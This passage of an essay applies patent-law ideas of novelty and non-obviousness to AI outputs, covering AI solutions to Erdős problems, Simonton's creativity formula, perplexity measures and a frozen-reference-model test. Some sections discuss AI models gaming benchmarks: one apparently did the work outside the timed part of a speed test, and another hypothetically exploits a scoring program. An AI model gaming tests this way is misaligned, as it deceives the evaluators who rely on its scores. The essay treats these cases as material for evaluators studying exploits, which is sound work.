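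The most careful accounting comes from a team led by Google DeepMind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave a research agent all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Software narrowed the answers to 212, and mathematicians could mark 200 of those definitely right or wrong. They found 63 correct. In 50 of the 63, however, the agent had answered a version of the question that Erdős did not mean, often a trivial one. The other 13 fell into these groups:

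| What the agent did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found a solution already in the literature | 5 |
| Produced a solution that people then found in the literature | 3 |
| Solved part of a problem, with no earlier solution found | 3 |
| Solved a whole problem, with no earlier solution found | 2 |

The number of apparently new results fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found more literature, without anyone finding a mathematical error. Searching the literature and working out what each problem was meant to ask took longer than checking the proofs. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the problem. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and they think it quite likely that people had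 also found the remaining solutions but never bothered to publish them.

One matching source is enough to show that a result was already known, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the result is new. How strongly it suggests novelty depends on who searched, where and for how long, so evaluators should report these details with their verdict.

### New results from old parts

By the summer of 2026, models were solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and complete solutions to these were much less likely to have already been published. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The model had used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. People then began to argue about whether the parts of a result were new, rather than the whole result.

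On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, objected that what OpenAI presented as its first innovation, using a tool called the Mellin transform, was in his 2016 paper. A web search for the obvious terms had returned that paper as the first hit. Another result showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that this result's key step combined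 ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. OpenAI later corrected its wording about the lack of progress.

Nobody had an earlier source for either result as a whole, so in patent terms a claim to the improved packing estimate would be new, though a claim to using the Mellin transform in this setting would not. Miller was deeply impressed by the estimate. He complained about credit, which scholars owe for each borrowed idea but which the novelty comparison does not measure. Inventive step is the test for whether combining the ideas took more than ordinary skill.

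The same pattern appeared in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In the most striking one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width before. Yet *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. DeepMind's team searched the literature for a few dozen answers, but doing the same for all 722 papers would take experts a very long time.

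Test designers can avoid part of the search by choosing problems with no published solution. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but whose solutions they have never put online. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten such problems, and referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, instead picked 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Either method stops a model from reciting a complete published answer, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. Security evaluators could likewise write a new program with a flaw. Nobody could have published an attack on that program, though the attack might still follow a textbook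 pattern.

### Does training data count as prior art?

Whether OpenAI trained its models on Miller's 2016 paper, as he is sure it did, wouldn't matter to a patent examiner. Prior art is what the public could have obtained, so an earlier public source defeats an inventor's claim even if the inventor never saw it. A private document doesn't become prior art because the inventor read it. If the inventor copied the idea from it, the legal question is who the true inventor was.

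A model's training data overlaps with the public record, but each contains things the other lacks. Developers may train on licensed archives, users' conversations and text written by other models, much of which outsiders cannot read. The training data leaves out everything published after the training cutoff, and probably a lot of older work that exists only on paper or behind a paywall.

Rotolo (2025), in *Human, All Too Human*, asks whether anything a model derives from its data can be "truly new", and proposes to treat novelty as dependent on that data. This is awkward as a test of novelty, because the same exploit could be new when one model produces it and old when another does. It works better as a test of what the model contributed. A model that produces a public solution shows real ability if the solution was absent from its training data and it had no means of looking it up. A solution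 that existed only in private training data is new to the public, but reproducing it shows little ability. It could still be dangerous, since the model may pass it on to anyone who asks.

Evaluators should therefore keep training data out of the prior art and check it separately. This is difficult because developers seldom let outsiders search their data, and finding a text there does not prove that the model drew on it. Feng and colleagues read the agent's logs for the three solutions later found in the literature and concluded that it had not copied them directly. But they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

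The two checks also need different dates. The natural date for checking the public record is the day the model produced the result. The date for checking the model's own knowledge is its training cutoff, which Gupta and Pruthi used, or the day of the test if the model could search the web. Evaluators should also save their search results, because rankings can change quickly. An hour after Miller found his paper at the top of the list, OpenAI's new posting had replaced it there.

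### Exploits and secret knowledge

Mathematicians eventually publish most of what they prove, but people who find flaws in software often have good reasons to keep quiet. A well-meaning researcher usually reports a flaw to the software's maintainers and gives them some weeks or months to fix it before publishing. Criminals and intelligence agencies may never publish what they find, and some companies repair a flaw without announcing it. A search of public sources will miss these unpublished flaws, so it will make exploits look new more often than they are.

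Patent law mostly disregards secret knowledge. If someone discovered something and kept it secret, a later inventor can generally still patent it, which makes sense in a system that rewards disclosure. One exception is an earlier patent application published only after the later inventor's filing date. But an invention needs very little publicity to count as public. In *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), an inventor had given a friend a pair of corset springs, which she wore for years where nobody could see them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the springs had been in public use because he had not asked her to keep them secret. By analogy, an exploit shared in a chat group whose members have not promised secrecy might be public, while one reported confidentially to a software company would not be.

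Once the company ships an update that repairs the flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what changed. A skilled person may then be able to work out the exploit, even if nobody has described it. The flaw was in software that the public could use before the update, but that alone does not make the exploit old, because a new use of a known thing can be novel.

How evaluators should treat secrets depends on what they want to know. The patent rule works well for judging whether a model gives ordinary attackers something they could not have found for themselves, since an exploit known only to an intelligence agency is out of their reach. But the rule can overstate the model's ability when the question is whether it has gone beyond the best human experts, because several people may have found the same flaw the year before and kept it to themselves. An evaluator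 can ask the maintainers whether they have a private report of the flaw. They can answer without giving details, though they don't know which flaws criminals are keeping secret. If they have a report that the model could not have seen, the model's find counts as independent rediscovery and is still evidence of ability.

Loopholes in benchmarks raise a similar difficulty. Publishing a list of known cheats makes it easy to check whether the next one is new, but developers may collect the list as training data. If the benchmark's designer withholds the list, nobody else can do the check.

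## Can the patent criteria be turned into a score?

A patent office grants or refuses a patent without scoring how inventive the invention is. People who evaluate AI models would often prefer a score, because they may have thousands of outputs and want to know whether a new model's outputs are more inventive than the previous model's. Psychologists who study creativity also wanted a score, and in 2012 one of them built a formula from the patent criteria.

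### Simonton's product

In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton complained that researchers had never agreed on a definition of creativity. Most required an idea to be new and useful. Simonton added the Patent Office's third requirement, that the idea not be obvious, and renamed it "surprise" because the word is less awkward. He gave each criterion a value between 0 and 1 and multiplied the three values to score the idea's creativity.

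Simonton multiplies the values because an idea that scores zero on any of them should score zero overall. Two bad inventions, which Simonton first used for a version with only two factors, illustrate this. A wheel invented today would be very useful but not new at all. An aeroplane built entirely of cinderblocks would be highly original but unable to fly. If Simonton added the values, both would count as very creative, the wheel for its usefulness and the aeroplane for its originality, but multiplying them gives both a score of zero. A patent office would also refuse both, since an application that fails on one ground fails altogether.

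Near the end of the article, Simonton restated the three values in terms of probabilities and prior knowledge. In Simonton's later *Scientific Creativity* (2021), the formula reads:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

- **p** is the initial probability of the idea. It is near 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and near 0 if it doesn't come up in the first attempt at the problem.
- **u** is how useful the idea turns out to be, from useless (0) to meeting every requirement (1).
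- **v** is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, from nothing (0) to certainty (1).

The first factor, 1 − p, is originality, and the last, 1 − v, is surprise or non-obviousness. In Simonton's example, an idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. A perpetual motion machine scores zero, however ingenious it looks, because it cannot work.

All three variables describe the experience of the person who had the idea, which departs greatly from patent law. Simonton's example is the Pelton water wheel, which two inventors in the California goldfields developed independently in the 1870s. To one of them, Hesse, it was a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device, and he did not apply for a patent. Pelton started from somewhere else and got the idea from a chance event involving splashing water. The formula gives Pelton a higher score than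 Hesse for the same machine. Under Section 103, how an invention was made does not matter, so a patent examiner comparing the two wheels with the same prior art would have to reach the same verdict on both. Anyone who applies the formula to an AI model has to decide whose p and v to measure.

### Scoring research proposals

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), Xu, Zou and colleagues at Stanford used the formula to score research proposals written by AI models. They suspected that models produce better ideas when given less information about the task, because a full description keeps them close to familiar methods.

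Five models (two versions of DeepSeek-V4, two of GLM-5 and Kimi-K3) worked on 12 tasks in biology, machine learning, neuroscience and the planning of space flights. One task was to rank genes by how strongly their activity is organised across a slice of tissue. The model first read a summary of the task, searched the literature, and chose one paper with one mechanism to borrow. Only then did it read the full task and write a program. The summaries varied in how much they gave away. One summary of the gene task mentioned no genes and spoke only of ranking features on a two-dimensional lattice. The team collected 112 proposals for each combination of model, task and summary, and estimated the variables as follows:

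- **For p**, GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the proposals into groups that expressed the same idea. If g of the n proposals are in a group, p is g/n. With a large n, 1 − p is close to 1 for nearly every idea, so the team defined originality as 1 − log g / log n. A unique idea gets 1, and an idea that every proposal shares gets 0.
- **For u**, the team ran each program and divided its improvement over a standard baseline by the largest improvement that any proposal had achieved on that task. A program that did no better than the baseline got 0.
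- **For v**, GPT-5.6-Luna read the task, the borrowed paper and the proposal, and gave a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with the same prompt plus the full task description, and with three prompts from earlier work: one to look for papers by analogy, one to search across different fields, and one to find whichever papers seemed most helpful ("no-domain"). The table averages creativity and utility over the top 1% of proposals and the other two columns over all proposals, so multiplying across a row does not give the creativity figure. The number after each ± is the standard error.

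| Method | Creativity (top 1%) | Utility (top 1%) | Originality (all) | Non-obviousness (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| Full information | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.492 ± 0.037 |
| Cross-domain | 0.369 ± 0.052 | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.263 ± 0.020 |
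| No-domain | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |

The last row best shows the formula's value. The top programs from the no-domain prompt worked about as well as those from the cross-domain prompt, so a benchmark that measured only performance would have rated the two equal. But the no-domain proposals resembled one another, and the AI judge rated most of them likely to succeed, so their creativity score was less than a third of the cross-domain score. Limiting the information clearly raised non-obviousness, but its advantage in utility over the full description is only about as large as the standard errors and may be due to chance.

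The second half of the study was about choosing which proposals to test. The team trained a small model on the results of 40,733 earlier proposals. This model could discard half of a new batch while keeping 79% of the top 5% by creativity. Language models that judged the programs by reading them did worse, even when given the results of four similar proposals.

Two of the three variables depend on a language model's judgment, so the team had five PhD-level researchers check them. For p, they looked at 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with 84% of the software's pairings but only 73% of its separations. In the other 27%, they thought the two proposals expressed the same idea.

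The second kind of error could matter a great deal, because most pairs in a batch of 112 are in different groups. If the 27% held for all of them, an idea that the software counted as unique would match about 30 of the other 111, and its originality would drop from 1 to about 0.27. The real effect is smaller if the sample contained an unusual number of similar-looking pairs. Even so, the originality scores, which are above 0.9 for three of the five methods, are probably too high.

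To check v, the researchers rated 150 successful proposals from 1 (obvious) to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at r = 0.56, so the judge's score accounts for about a third of the variation in theirs. They also rated the limited-information proposals higher than the analogical ones, by 3.64 to 2.97. That supports the ranking of the two methods, but v is too noisy to settle a dispute about a single proposal. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the AI judge and how much from differences between people.

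### One score by hand

Suppose that 4 of 112 proposals share an idea. Each has an originality of 1 − log 4 / log 112 = 1 − 1.386/4.718, or about 0.71. The baseline program for the task scores 0.50, the best proposal scores 0.70, and one of the four scores 0.62, so its utility is (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 0.6. The AI judge sets v at 0.3, which indicates some reason to expect success. The proposal's creativity score is then 0.71 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.30.

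A different judge might have set v at 0.6, which would cut the score to 0.17. If Simonton's original 1 − p replaced the logarithm, that term would be 1 − 4/112, or 0.96, and the score would be 0.40.

The logarithmic version also has a less visible problem, because originality depends on how many proposals the evaluator collects. The expression 1 − log g / log n equals −log p / log n, so for a given p it shrinks as n grows. An idea that makes up one in 28 proposals scores 1 in a batch of 28, 0.71 in a batch of 112, and 0.47 in a batch of 1,120. Xu and colleagues used only batches of 112 in their comparison, so this does not affect their table, but their figures are not comparable with those from a study that used another batch size.

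### Improbable text

Generating and sorting 112 proposals is a lot of work for one score. A cheaper approach takes a finished text and calculates how likely a language model would have been to write it. Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the usual measure of how well they predicted an existing text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

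N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a perplexity of k means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among k equally likely options.

Lee (2022), in *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models*, raised the possibility that improbability could measure non-obviousness. Lee trained a family of models called PatentGPT-J on US patents from 1976 to 2020, and reasoned that a model that has generalised from so much prior art might approximate the skilled person. Anything to which the model assigns a low probability might then count as non-obvious. Lee left this as an open question for legal scholars and did not test it.

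Lee's experiments measured the share of keystrokes a writer would save by accepting a model's suggestions, but they also illustrate the problem with treating unpredictable text as inventive. The best result was 56.8% on 500 claims from patents granted in 2022, and 18.2% on a story by the older model GPT-2 about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. If unpredictability were the test, the story would score as far more inventive than the patents. Patent claims are predictable partly because lawyers write them in formulaic language. One claim to a mower, on which the model saved 65.9%, repeatedly uses the phrase "operably engaged".

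Examiners had also accepted all 500 claims. A real test of Lee's suggestion would compare them with claims that examiners had rejected as obvious, to see whether the rejected claims are more predictable to the model.

The evidence on scientific papers is better. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured the perplexity of more than two million papers using five open models. The papers came out just after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised them. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising had higher perplexity on average than those rated unsurprising. So did papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs. But the papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. In the humanities, however, the least surprising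 work received the most praise.

Improbability therefore identifies unusual work, but it cannot distinguish brilliant work from work that is merely odd. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports a similar result for short expressions. A rise of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that readers would call an expression creative, but readers did not consider the vast majority of the most novel expressions creative.

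It is also unclear how much perplexity reflects ideas rather than wording. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compares several automatic measures and concludes that perplexity captures fluency, not conceptual novelty. Zhang and Evans disagree, because replacing words in an abstract with synonyms shifted its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. A shift of that size matters little in averages over thousands of papers, but it can matter for a single text. In a bell-shaped distribution, half a standard deviation would move a middling paper past about a fifth of the others. An AI model could gain that much by giving a known exploit an unusual name and description.

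### The distance between two bodies of work

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Charting the Parrot's Song*, gave up on scoring single outputs and compared whole collections. Their argument is that both AI output and prior art are practically endless, so some matches will turn up by chance and do not show that the AI is copying. They use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which works in four steps:

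1. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar numbers.
2. A function called a kernel converts the distance between any two items into a similarity.
3. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two.
4. To see whether the result could be chance, a program shuffles all the items into two random collections many times and repeats the calculation.

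If the average similarity is 0.8 within each collection and 0.7 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.7) = 0.2. Two collections from the same source would give about zero.

Mukherjee and Chang applied this measure to paintings by people and imitations by two image generators. The difference from the human work was 0.113 for one generator and 0.081 for the other, both far beyond chance, and ten images from each source were enough to detect it reliably. People can tell which of these pictures are AI-made only about 58% of the time. Mukherjee and Chang take the results as evidence that AI systems do more than repeat their training data, and they suggest the measure as a possible tool for judging the non-obviousness of AI inventions.

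The measure detects difference, which can have many causes besides invention. The two generators differed more from each other (0.144) than either did from the human painters, but this could mean only that each has its own style. In a trial run on handwritten digits, the threes differed from the fives by 0.66, although that difference involves no invention. An earlier study, *Psittacines of Innovation?* (Mukherjee, 2024), had GPT-4-Turbo write 6,000 titles for crowdfunding projects. The generated titles differed as a group from real Kickstarter titles, yet 56 of them contained the brand name "Quantum Quests".

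Under patent law, one earlier source with every element of a claim defeats it, even if everything else the inventor has made is original, whereas a single match hardly moves an average over hundreds of items. With a single exploit, there is nothing to average. The measure would be more useful with the model's usual output as the baseline, the fourth of those described earlier. An evaluator could compare a new model's transcripts with its predecessor's and read them closely if the two sets differ, without treating the difference as a sign of inventiveness.

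### What the formula would do with an exploit

Of the three approaches, only Simonton's formula includes usefulness, so it can at least give a score of zero to an odd idea that does not work. Nobody seems to have used it to score exploits. An evaluator who tried would have trouble with each variable.

Utility depends on the scoring program, which can give too little or too much credit. The airline benchmark gave Claude Opus 4.5 no credit for upgrading the ticket, so u would be zero, although the customer got the new flight. A model that cheats can get too much credit. Suppose that another proposal in the worked example exploits the scoring program to get a perfect 1.00. The largest improvement is now 0.50 instead of 0.20, so the honest proposal's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.24 and its creativity from 0.30 to 0.12. The cheat has a utility of 1, and if it is also rare and unexpected, it becomes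 the most creative proposal in the batch. This would help someone looking for exploits, but it would make the other proposals' scores useless.

Originality has a worse defect. Xu and colleagues state that it measures rarity among the generator's own proposals, not novelty in the literature. A model that copies a published attack in one run out of 112 gets full marks for originality, and only the judge who sets v might notice the copying. A model that finds an excellent new attack in all 112 runs gets zero for originality, which makes the product zero, even though an attacker would find that model much more useful. Patent law does not penalize inventors for being able to repeat their inventions.

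The formula also combines p and v differently from how American courts combine their nearest legal equivalents. A challenger must prove both a reason to try the combination and a reasonable expectation of success. Roughly translated, p is the chance that a skilled person would have tried the idea, and v is the confidence that it would succeed. The invention is obvious only when both are high, so its non-obviousness is closer to 1 − p · v than to (1 − p)(1 − v). Suppose nearly every expert would have tried an approach (p = 0.9) with little hope of success (v = 0.1), and it works perfectly. Simonton calls this kind of success a lucky guess, and his formula gives it 0.09, while the legal version gives it 0.91.

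Evaluators would do better to report the three numbers separately than to multiply them, and to include the result of a search for prior art. A low originality figure would then show that the model finds the exploit reliably, without cancelling evidence that the exploit was hard to foresee. Measuring how often a separate model finds the same exploit would also tell evaluators more about obviousness, because p would then describe something closer to a skilled person than to the inventor.

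## Who is the skilled person when the inventor is a model?

Anyone who counts how often a separate model finds the same exploit has to choose which model to use. Patent lawyers have been arguing about a similar choice, because many researchers now work with AI. If chemists routinely ask a model to suggest molecules, a molecule it suggests straight away is arguably routine too, even if no chemist would have thought of it unaided. A patent office that imagines a skilled person without AI would then grant monopolies for everyday work. But if it imagines one with a powerful enough model, everything may look obvious and nobody could get a patent.

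### The law so far

American courts have recognized before that the skilled person's tools improve. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), which surveys the debate as it affects drug research, cites *In re Kubin* (2009). In that case, the Federal Circuit reasoned that isolating a particular gene, once unpredictable, had become predictable because cloning methods were reliable and well known. The same court had accepted in 2007 that a technique can be routine even if it takes a great deal of time, money and effort.

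In *Alivecor, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the Federal Circuit treated machine learning as one of the skilled person's tools. AliveCor had accused the Apple Watch of infringing its heart-monitoring patents. Fenwick's *Healthtech Patents* (2025) explains that those patents applied machine learning to optical pulse readings to detect irregular heart rhythms, while earlier work had applied it to the heart's electrical signals. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board found the patents obvious, and the court agreed. According to Mondaq, the Board noted that skilled people already had "both interest and success in adapting machine learning to various biomedical applications".

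Ni takes the ruling to mean that the skilled person can use published machine-learning algorithms, adjust them and try them on new kinds of data. That seems right, but machine learning was part of AliveCor's product, so the court did not have to decide whether a skilled person would have asked an AI model to come up with the product.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had put that wider question to the public a year earlier in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered prior art, the skilled person's knowledge and the decisions that depend on them. The last of the 15 questions listed in USPTO slides for a listening session was whether Congress should amend the patent statute. Ni reports that the drug company Amgen objected to assuming that the skilled person uses AI, arguing that a person with such a tool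 would have extraordinary skill. The industry's trade association called the use of AI in drug discovery highly experimental. In May 2024, the USPTO's director announced that the office would rarely require applicants to disclose their use of AI, which makes it hard for examiners to find out how common such use is.

*AI and inventive step* (2026), by the patent firm Carpmaels, expects no early change to the core test in Europe. An examiner there would ask whether the skilled person would have used AI and, if so, whether they would have picked the claimed solution from its output. The firm suggests that applicants may benefit from using in-house tools, because a skilled person does not routinely have them. Ni worries about the same effect, since the prior art excludes confidential data and models. A drug company's routine output can therefore look inventive to a skilled person who has only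 public ones. Similarly, if an AI company compared its unreleased model with public models, the unreleased model's routine output would look inventive.

### Better tools or a different person

Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA* (the American acronym for the skilled person), would leave the standard unchanged. Romm treats AI as a tool and argues that once it is widely used in a field, courts should assume that the skilled person has used it. Maurice Schellekens, whose 2022 article Ni discusses, likewise expects the bar to rise automatically as better AI comes into normal use. This approach ties the standard to what workers actually do, but Ni objects that it gives examiners no procedure for working out what a person with such a tool would have found.

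Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024) suggest in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI* that the patent office could keep its own generative models, indexed by month, year or even day. An examiner would query the model from the right date to estimate what a skilled worker could have got from a commercial system at the time. This would be especially useful in court, where judges often consider a patent many years after the filing date and cannot forget what has happened since.

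Another scholar in Ni's survey, Gurgula, would give the skilled person the best AI available. The idea comes from an English judgment on human growth hormone, in which the court assumed that a hypothetical research team had the best available equipment. Under this standard, examiners would not have to define an average model. Ni objects that the standard in American law is ordinary skill, and that it is hard to establish years later which model was best. The owner of the best model would also be at a disadvantage, because that model's results would be the most likely to look obvious.

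In *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test*, Reinbold proposes defining the skilled person as someone with ordinary skill in using AI. The examiner would ask whether such a user would have chosen the same algorithm and data, had a reason to modify the algorithm, and expected it to work. This test gives the user credit for good preparation, but it could make the same molecule obvious or not depending on how someone obtained it. Ni points out that this is difficult to reconcile with Section 103. The test also wouldn't help an evaluator who has only the model's output.

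### Abbott's machine

The most radical proposal is to replace the skilled person with a machine. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott (2019) would first add the "technologies used by active workers" to the factors that courts consider when they set the level of skill. Once most research in a field relies on inventive machines, meaning software that would count as an inventor if it were human, Abbott argues that such a machine should become the skilled person. Otherwise, average workers using these machines could patent their routine results.

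Written Description (2017), a patent law blog, questioned whether this was necessary, since a court could reach the same result by asking what an ordinary person with ordinary machines would have found obvious. The verdicts might well be the same, but a machine has the advantage that someone can run it.

Abbott illustrates the change with a lawsuit between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining oil. One side's expert put ordinary skill at a bachelor's degree in chemistry or engineering plus some experience, and the other's put it at a doctorate. The judge settled on a master's degree with two or three years of experience. Abbott wrote in 2019 that a court hearing a similar case then should also assume that this chemist has a computer that lists every known catalyst and tests variations on a design. Ten years later, chemists might specify the properties they want and have software design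 the catalyst, and the court would use the software, rather than the chemist, as the standard for obviousness.

Abbott doubted that judges could imagine what a machine would find obvious, and so proposed the reproducibility test, under which an invention is obvious if a standard machine can reproduce it with sufficient ease. The test would go roughly as follows:

1. The examiner finds out whether inventive machines are the standard means of research in the field or on the particular problem.
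2. The examiner chooses the machine or machines. If one system has 35% of the market and another 20%, using only the leader would be unfair to its owner. Abbott would use both and refuse the patent only if both find the invention obvious.
3. Each machine gets the problem, the prior art, other public data and a limited time. For a catalyst, Abbott suggests a day.
4. The examiner checks whether the output contains the substance of the claim.

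Abbott thought it more practical to ask experts what the machine could reproduce than to run it, because running it would require the patent office to have access to a private company's system. The great advantage of running it, though, is that a machine cannot reason backwards from an invention it has never seen.

A health insurer might give an AI system the records of millions of members and find a new use for an old drug. A copy of the system without those records could not repeat the discovery. Abbott accepts this because patent law already excludes private data from the prior art, and expects private data to matter less as machines improve. Ni doubts that this will happen in drug research, which needs many kinds of data from several stages of development. Carpmaels adds that small differences in training data, labelling or model settings can change the output, and that publications seldom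 contain enough detail to rebuild a model exactly.

Software that produces semi-random output will eventually reproduce almost anything, so somebody has to set a limit. Abbott says it would be unreasonable to allow the software millions of years, but Ni sees no easy way to decide how many attempts to allow.

**Predictability.** Abbott hoped the test would make verdicts more consistent. Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018) replied that the result would still depend on how someone worded the problem for the machine. For many inventions, finding the problem was the difficult part, and a well-worded prompt already identifies the problem for the machine.

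The prompt's wording is the most serious of these difficulties. An examiner can state a time limit and let readers judge whether it was reasonable, but a hint in the wording is harder to notice.

### Do machines lack flashes of insight?

Perritt holds that machines cannot have flashes of insight, and so expects some human inventions to remain patentable even when judged against a machine version of the skilled person, a CHOSITA ("computer having ordinary skill in the art"). Perritt contrasts Thomas Edison, whose engineers experimented methodically, with Nikola Tesla, who Perritt says thought of the alternating-current motor suddenly. Perritt believes such insights lie outside the patterns in a model's training data, so a machine could not derive them from the prior art.

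The mathematics of 2026 does not fit this view well. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and most people would call it an insight if a mathematician had produced it. OpenAI's later results on groups and the zeta function are closer to Edison's method because they relied on combining existing ideas, but specialists could have combined those ideas and had not.

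Perritt could answer that the models only searched very quickly through known material. This may be true, since a finished proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it. But if an idea counts as a flash only when no machine could have had it, no machine result could be evidence against the theory. A better defence is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a model can check its reasoning without building anything. Perritt's distinction may remain valid for longer in the case of motors and medicines, but it is probably wrong as a general claim about what machines can find.

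Only the emphasis on unpredictability remains from Perritt's argument, and an evaluator can measure unpredictability. If a particular reference model hardly ever produces an idea, the idea is not obvious to that model.

### Freezing a reference model

The reproducibility test should be easier to run on AI models than on catalysts. A developer usually still has its earlier models, so it does not need another company's permission. The task is already written down, and a program can often check the answer. Because Abbott's test and the dated models of Haque and colleagues were both proposed for patents, the procedure below illustrates how they might carry over to AI outputs.

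Suppose a new model gets a high score on a speed test by doing the work outside the timed part of the program, as Claude Mythos Preview did. An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Write down the claim and decide what will count as the same strategy.
2. Choose a reference model whose training ended before the trick or the new model's transcripts could have reached its training data.
3. Give it the same task, tools and budget that the new model had.
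4. Run it 100 times, each time from a fresh start, and count how often it uses the strategy.
5. Run the new model 100 times under the same conditions.

The last step matters because evaluators tend to notice a strategy when it succeeds. If the new model finds the strategy only once in 1,000 tries, it would fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 failures by the older model would not show that the two models differ.

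The evaluator should give the reference model the task in its original wording, because a question such as "could any of this work happen before the clock starts?" nearly gives away the trick. If the new model found the exploit without a set task, the evaluator has to write a problem for the reference model and should publish the wording.

A reference model may also fail to find the trick because its training discourages cheating. The evaluator could add a second set of runs in which the model is told to look for loopholes. If it finds the trick only in these runs, it is able to use the trick but would not do so unprompted. The runs without the instruction are a better guide to what an ordinary user would see, but the second set matters more for security because an attacker has reason to ask for loopholes.

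Knowledge is harder to equalise, because the European skilled person has access to all the prior art, while a model has only what it retained from training and what its tools can retrieve. If the reference model fails to find a strategy, the strategy may not have been obvious, or the model may have lacked information about a published technique. A searchable archive of documents from before the fixed date would reduce this problem. The result also applies only to that reference model, and does not show that a person would have failed. Abbott notes that supercomputers struggle with visual intuition that most toddlers have, and a travel agent may spot a ticketing loophole that a model misses.

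### How many tries?

Suppose that the reference model fails in all 100 tries. If its chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually consider a success rate p compatible with 100 straight failures if it would produce them at least 5% of the time. The largest such p solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. The model might therefore succeed in as many as 3% of tries. At that rate, another 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

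The true rate could also be far lower, or zero. If the evaluator started by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after 100 failures the chance of a success in the next 100 tries is 1 − 101/201, or about half. Most evaluators would expect a strange exploit to be rare, so they would estimate a lower chance. But 100 failures do not show that the model cannot produce the strategy.

The next table gives the chance of at least one success for different rates and budgets.

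| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a strategy has a success rate of 0.1%, a hobbyist who makes ten tries will almost certainly miss it, while a criminal group that makes 10,000 will almost certainly find it. "Not obvious" therefore means little unless the verdict states the search effort, for example that a named model did not find the strategy in 100 tries, with certain tools and a certain amount of computing per try. Evaluators can partly answer the complaint that any limit is arbitrary by matching the limit to the relevant attacker's resources, or by reporting the success rate and letting readers apply their own limit.

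One success in 10,000 tries is useful only to somebody who can recognise it. Software can pick out many successful exploits, because the score jumps or the program crashes, but a chemist with 10,000 candidate drugs would have to test them. The same success rate can therefore make an exploit easy to obtain and a drug very hard to find. American law similarly requires a reasonable expectation of success, as well as a reason to try, before an invention counts as obvious.

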